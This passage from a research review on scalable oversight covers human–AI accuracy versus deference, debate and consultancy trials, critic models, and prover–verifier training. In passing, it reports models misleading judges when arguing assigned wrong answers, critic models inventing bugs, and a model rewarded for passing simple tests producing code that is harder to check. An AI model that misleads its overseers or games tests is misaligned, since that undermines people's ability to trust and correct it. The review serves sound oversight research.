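To reduce this advantage, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, one on each subject. The researchers picked the questions so that the model had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. (The paper's method section names the model as GPT-3.5, while its introduction names GPT-4.)

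Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model and then answered again. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question. The instructions recommended the strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Some knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning made a model more accurate, but this had no significant effect.

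Accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it. The model alone scored 75 percent, so participants would have done better by copying its answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and in 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. But their overall score implies that they also got about 103 of the 576 questions wrong that the model had got right.

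Reading both arguments helped people on the questions the model had got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Overall, people who saw the arguments scored 73 percent and those who did not scored 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments made people's probability estimates slightly less accurate, probably because people who had not seen them trusted the model more, and it was usually right.

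The second study gave people more time and let them look things up. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they read a detailed answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without using AI. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested researching.

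People with the list scored 73 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested questions were likely to help. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73 percent, though their scores varied much more. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers.

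Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching the web, even when the answer was wrong. So did a later group who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them may come to trust the conclusion too. This explanation is plausible, but web searches may also return misleading results on the questions that a model gets wrong, so confirmation bias may not explain all of the increase.

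### Deference as the baseline

If researchers compare people only with their unaided performance, a method can look successful even if people would have done better by deferring to the model. In Recchia's first study, conversation raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, but deferring to the model would have raised it by 20.

A person does better than deference if the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they spoil. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The condition is

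c × (1 − a) > w × a

In the first study, people corrected about 38 percent of the model's errors but replaced about 18 percent of its correct answers with wrong ones. The model was right 75 percent of the time, so to do better than accepting every answer, people would have had to keep that second figure below about 12.5 percent. Accepting every answer gets harder to beat as models improve. If the model were right 95 percent of the time and people still corrected 38 percent of its errors, they would have to replace fewer than 2 percent of its correct answers with wrong ones.

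The false positive rate matters as well as accuracy, and it is 100 percent for someone who always defers to the model, because they accept every wrong answer. Participants in the first study disagreed with about 175 of the model's answers. Of these, 72 (41 percent) were wrong, compared with 25 percent of all its answers. Participants' disagreement was a useful reason to ask an expert, but a poor reason to overrule the model, since most of the disputed answers were right.

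The same problem appears in research on other kinds of AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

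In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone, the AI scored 73 percent, and the two together scored 69 percent. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81 percent alone, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, people are worst at using a model's advice when the model is better at the task than they are, which is the situation scalable oversight has to deal with.

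Most of those experiments did not involve language models, so the researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

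Feedback may help people learn when to trust a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants learned whether they had been right, and with worse results when they did not. The studies differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. People who supervise a model on questions that nobody else can answer would not have this feedback.

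### Debates about hidden texts

In theory, a debate between two models lets a limited judge settle questions far too hard for the judge alone, if the debaters play perfectly. The first trials with people were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns did not help people without full access to the story answer QuALITY questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

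*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reported a better result. The debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. People judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on interactive proof, write that many of the mistakes under consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

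Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They found that debate helped both people and weaker models, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Under consultancy, stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whichever side they argued. This is the most encouraging result for debate, because it suggests that persuasiveness can help judges rather than mislead them when the debater has an opponent.

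In this kind of consultancy, however, the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to it is no better than guessing. In real use, a model usually argues for its own answer, and may be right far more often. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern frontier model that chose which answer to argue for.

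Hiding the text also makes the judge's task easier in one respect. A debater can quote the sentence that settles a question about a story, and any judge who reads English will understand it, but a judge shown the decisive line of an advanced proof may not know what it means. Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than reasoning about it better.

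These trials are therefore a good simulation of supervising work that is too long to read, such as a large program with one wrong line, but they provide much less evidence about work that is too difficult for the judge to understand.

### A human trial without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested debate in October 2026 without giving the debaters a secret text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were non-experts who agreed not to look anything up. They chose the statement they believed before and after reading one debate, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

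One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government had restricted an existing market for these flights, and the false one was that it had given up exploratory research because the flights were not viable. As in the trials with hidden texts, the judge mainly needed a fact, and the debater for the true statement could supply it by pointing out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976.

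The table compares people who judged the statements they had seen debated, people who then judged a different pair of statements on the same topic, and people who questioned a single adviser.

| Method | People | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same statements | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, related statements | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
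| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant. After the debate, 21 percent of judges had changed from the false statement to the true one, and 4 percent had changed the other way. Under consultancy, nearly equal numbers of judges changed in each direction, but judges' confidence rose the most.

Debate clearly helped people correct false beliefs, but the trial is weak evidence that it leaves them with more accurate beliefs than consultancy does. The debate group's accuracy started 10 percentage points lower than the consultancy group's, so it had more room to improve. It ended 9 points higher, but with groups of this size the standard error of that difference is about 7.6 points. The debate group's final accuracy was also only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

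Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related statements, because accuracy after the debate was nearly the same in the first two rows. But the result for related statements was not significantly better than chance. The similar averages may also be a coincidence, since the difference between the rows could be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

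Deferring to a model would have worked far better than debate here. Five commercial models that answered the same kind of question without a debate scored between 85 and 93 percent. Carro's experiment still tests whether people can resist a model arguing for a false claim, which deference can't do. Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the statements without having experts verify them.

Carro and colleagues also examined two ways of using several judges. They grouped the judgements of people who had read the same debate in threes, and the majority was right 43 percent of the time before the debate and 63 percent after it. In a separate experiment, people discussed a debate with one another after reading it, and their accuracy hardly changed (63.0 to 62.2 percent). Independent votes therefore seem a better use of additional judges than discussion, although the researchers formed the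 voting groups only after the experiment.

### Model judges and gaps in skill

A gap in skill is easier to study when the judges are models. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent. The larger models already knew most of the answers, which left them little room to improve.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used harder tasks with answers that a program can check: competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the stronger model had no information that the judge lacked. The gap in ability was largest between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve 12.5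 percent.

A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. The baseline was a version of consultancy in which the stronger model defended its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than consultancy with assigned sides, because the model did not have to defend an answer it would not have given. The table shows how much the critic raised the macro-F1 of the judge's verdicts, a score that here gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

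| Stronger model → judge | Task | Improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. For example, a critic could give an input on which a program failed, and the judge could check it.

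Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help a judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a clear improvement, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when given a critique. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. The study tested only five pairings, so the conditions are a reasonable hypothesis but not an established rule.

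The second condition probably matters for people too. Many of Recchia's participants had little way to check the model's claims, and they were less accurate when they relied on their own impressions. But Elasky's judges were models, which can follow a long program faster than most people can. The experiment shows that critics can help some models judge more skilled ones, but not that they can help a person without the relevant training do the same.

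### Critiques and easier solutions

In Elasky's experiment, a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further exchanges between the critic and the stronger model made no measurable difference. This result supports having one model list the flaws in another's work and a person check the list, which is simpler than debate.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. A critic model therefore has to improve along with the model whose work it examines, and it's not obvious which will improve faster.

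In 2024, OpenAI applied the method to code with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs. It also helped people find errors, but it sometimes invented bugs. An invented bug does less harm when the reader can easily rule it out, as a programmer can by running the code on the input that supposedly breaks it. Someone reading a critique of a legal argument may have no such test, and may reject a sound argument because the objection sounds expert.

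The same problem can affect a model's explanations of its own answers. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which explanations helped people work faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. A separate critic need not defend the original answer, but people still have to check its objections.

In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A judge who sees only one step can doubt it because the reason for it appears elsewhere, or accept it because the problem lies in how it fits with another step.

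Another approach is to train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a smaller model (the verifier) judges them. Training rewards the prover for solutions that the verifier can evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2024 that this also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. In Wen's experiment, by contrast, rewarding a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests made its programs harder for people to check.

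This result is promising because the method improves the work that people receive without requiring more skill or effort from them. But the method makes the reasoning easier to read, which doesn't directly make the conclusion true. It also depends on the small verifier and human readers finding similar things difficult. A long chain of trivial steps, for example, might be easy for a small model to check but exhausting for a person.

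### From known answers to originality

People did not judge whether work was original in any of these trials. The trials of conversation and research guidance used multiple-choice questions, and those of debate used questions about texts, factual statements, programs and puzzles. The trials of critiques were about finding flaws in summaries and code, and those of prover–verifier training were about whether solutions were correct. Their results may not hold for judgements of originality, because the decisive evidence may be a paper that neither the judge nor the model knows.

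Critiques seem the easiest of these methods to adapt to judging originality, because a critic could name an earlier source instead of describing a flaw. People could easily spot an invented reference, but they would take longer to rule out a real paper that the critic had misdescribed, especially if they were outside the field.

Debate about originality would be less balanced, because the debater arguing that the work is unoriginal could win by producing a source, while the other could only explain how each suggested source differs from the work.

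A sandwiching experiment could measure how much such help improves people's judgements. Researchers could disguise published ideas as new proposals, as Liu and colleagues did to test automatic novelty checks, and mix them with proposals for which specialists had searched thoroughly and found no source. People from a neighbouring field would judge all the proposals, with and without a critic. The experiment could measure how often people accept old ideas as new more reliably than how often they wrongly reject new ones, because the disguised ideas are known to be old, while the specialists may have missed a source for the others.
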